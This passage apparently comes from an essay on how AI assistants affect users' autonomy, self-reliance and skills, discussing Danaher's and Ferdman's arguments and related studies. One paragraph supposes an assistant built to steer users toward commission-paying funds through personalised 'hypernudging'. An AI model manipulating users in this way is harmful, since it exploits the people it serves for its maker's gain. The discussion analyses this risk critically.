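Users may not understand how the assistant arrived at its recommendation. Danaher replies that they can still have an understandable reason to defer to it, as they might to an adviser, and that the problem becomes serious only if they defer without thinking. A current assistant will also explain its choice if asked, which makes Raz's condition easy to meet in theory. But in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made people more confident without helping them recognise wrong answers.

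The assistant may help with options, since few people can compare 40 funds and a shortlist of three may suit them better. The risk of manipulation is greater. A company could have its assistant favour funds that pay it a commission, and adjust its approach to each customer. The legal scholar Karen Yeung calls this kind of personalised, constantly updated influence "hypernudging".

Danaher thinks critics exaggerate the danger, because outside influences have always partly shaped people's preferences. For centuries the Church shaped the choices of ordinary Europeans, often more restrictively than an app does. But Danaher agrees that manipulation is a real risk and that individuals can't deal with it alone. The paper advises users to consider who made the assistant and why, especially when there are few enough options to compare without help.

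Danaher also says that people should trust their own judgement about whether assistants make their lives better, since nobody knows better than they do whether a choice has made them happy. That may be true of happiness, but people can enjoy using an assistant and still misjudge how it affects their skills or learning. The Turkish students with the guided tutor, for example, thought they had done better in the exam when they had not.

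### Self-reliance

Self-reliance is the ability to manage without help, and people can have it without autonomy. A soldier who can survive alone in a forest may still go only where an officer sends them. A patient who chooses heart surgery after weighing the risks acts autonomously, though they depend completely on the surgeon.

Nobody is fully self-reliant, and it would be strange to try to be. People depend on doctors, accountants and reference books, and most of what they know comes from others. Boyd describes humans as "rational and dependent animals" who become autonomous through their relationships. Clark and Chalmers suggest that a person's beliefs could lie partly in their accountant or a close partner. Someone with type 1 diabetes depends on insulin far more than almost anyone depends on a chatbot, and there is nothing wrong with that. So if depending on an assistant is objectionable,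 the degree of dependence can't be the reason.

Whether people depend on help matters less than whether someone would notice if it went wrong. Most patients can't judge a surgeon's technique, but colleagues and regulators can. Someone who takes legal advice from an assistant may be the only person who sees it. If they can't judge it, a mistake could go unnoticed until the case reaches court.

Dependence is also worse when people can't easily switch to an alternative. A patient who distrusts a doctor can usually find another, and a reader can buy a different encyclopedia. People who keep years of notes and conversations with a single assistant may find it hard to switch, and then have little defence if the company raises its prices or changes what the assistant recommends.

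People who depend on an assistant should also know that they do, which is a matter of metacognition. Surgical patients don't think they could have done the operation themselves, but a manager who has approved a hundred contracts drafted by an assistant might come to think they understand contract law, and then negotiate a contract without help. An accurate view of what they can do alone would protect them even if they never learned any law.

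Finally, it matters what people hand over. Someone can ask an accountant how to pay less tax, or a doctor how to lower their blood pressure, and still decide for themselves what to do with the money or the extra years. If they also let an assistant decide what they should want, they give up some autonomy as well as some self-reliance. People often talk such decisions over with friends, and doing so with an assistant need not be different as long as they make up their own mind.

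### Surroundings that discourage practice

Most advice about dependence is that individuals should think before they ask and practise the skills they want to keep. Ferdman argues that this wrongly puts the responsibility on individuals. Learning to think well is hard, and people do it partly because the world around them requires and rewards it. If an assistant is always available and everyone else uses one, only "virtuous superheroes" will keep up the effort.

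Ferdman calls surroundings like these capacity-hostile environments. They give people little opportunity or encouragement to develop and use core human capacities such as understanding, creativity, forming relationships and exerting willpower. A capacity-conducive environment does the opposite, as a public library does by making it easy to read and to meet other readers. People also learn skills from others who have them, and come to value those skills by practising alongside them. A society in which few people practise careful reasoning would therefore have fewer people to teach it and less desire to learn it.

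Ferdman's main example is planning one's life. A person who makes their own plan has to decide what matters to them, fit it around other people and change it when something goes wrong. Someone who asks an assistant for a plan and follows it skips much of this. Ferdman describes a scheduling app that arranges the day's tasks, reminds the user to take breaks and prompts them to write in a journal in the evening. Ferdman argues that the user may gradually get used to responding to prompts and no longer start things on their own.

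A prompt doesn't always have this effect, though. In Kewenig and colleagues' experiment, people who had answered an assistant's questions about their goals gave clearer goals on the next task, without the questions. Ferdman also accepts that asking an assistant to arrange a day's appointments does no harm by itself, and that some automation, such as the washing machine, frees people from drudgery. The concern is that one assistant could take over many activities at once, leaving people nowhere to practise.

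Some evidence supports the structural argument's claim about willpower. For example, the students who rated a guided chatbot better for learning still used a plain one more. The evidence that people's core capacities are declining is much weaker. Ferdman cites the survey by Lee and colleagues and the Polish colonoscopy study, but neither can show that AI caused a decline. The structural argument is therefore more useful for explaining why people would fail to practise than for proving that they are losing the capacities it describes.

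Ferdman suggests that designers limit the length of sessions, present assistants as a way to practise planning, and have the software encourage people to talk to someone. Assistants could also make unexpected suggestions, which people would have to explore and think about. These ideas are untested, and a person given an unexpected suggestion might think about it or just ask for another one.

### Letting some skills go

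People have always given up skills, and Ferdman agrees that this is often harmless. Losing the ability to hunt, weave baskets or write computer code may not matter, but losing the ability to reason or form friendships always does.

People exercise their general capacities through particular skills. A programmer does much of their reasoning in code, and a student learns to build an argument by writing essays. If they give up the skill, they may lose the capacity too, unless they use it elsewhere. The cognitive training research described earlier gives some hope that losing one skill does little harm to others. That is more reassuring for someone who gives up essay writing but still argues with friends every week than for someone who hands over every activity in which they used to construct an argument.

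People can also disagree with perfectionism. Someone who thinks a good life is a happy one may see no loss in giving up a difficult skill they disliked. Even a perfectionist has to accept that time is limited. A person caring for a sick parent might let an assistant plan their week and spend the hours they save with the parent. Making assistants slower or less helpful to give people more practice would take away some of that time.

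Letting a skill go is most reasonable when people know what they are giving up and could have kept it. An adult who has read maps for 30 years and now prefers satellite navigation meets both conditions, but a child who has never planned an afternoon or written a paragraph without an assistant meets neither, because the child can't compare living with an assistant to living without one. This is a reason for schools to require some unaided work, even if many students later choose to stop doing it.

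A choice that is reasonable for one person can have bad results when everyone makes it. Most people can safely forget how to do long division, since plenty of others would notice if calculators started giving wrong answers. If nearly all lawyers left their legal reasoning to the same few assistants, each lawyer might save time and serve clients well. But few people would still be able to catch a mistake that all those assistants made, or teach a student how to find one.
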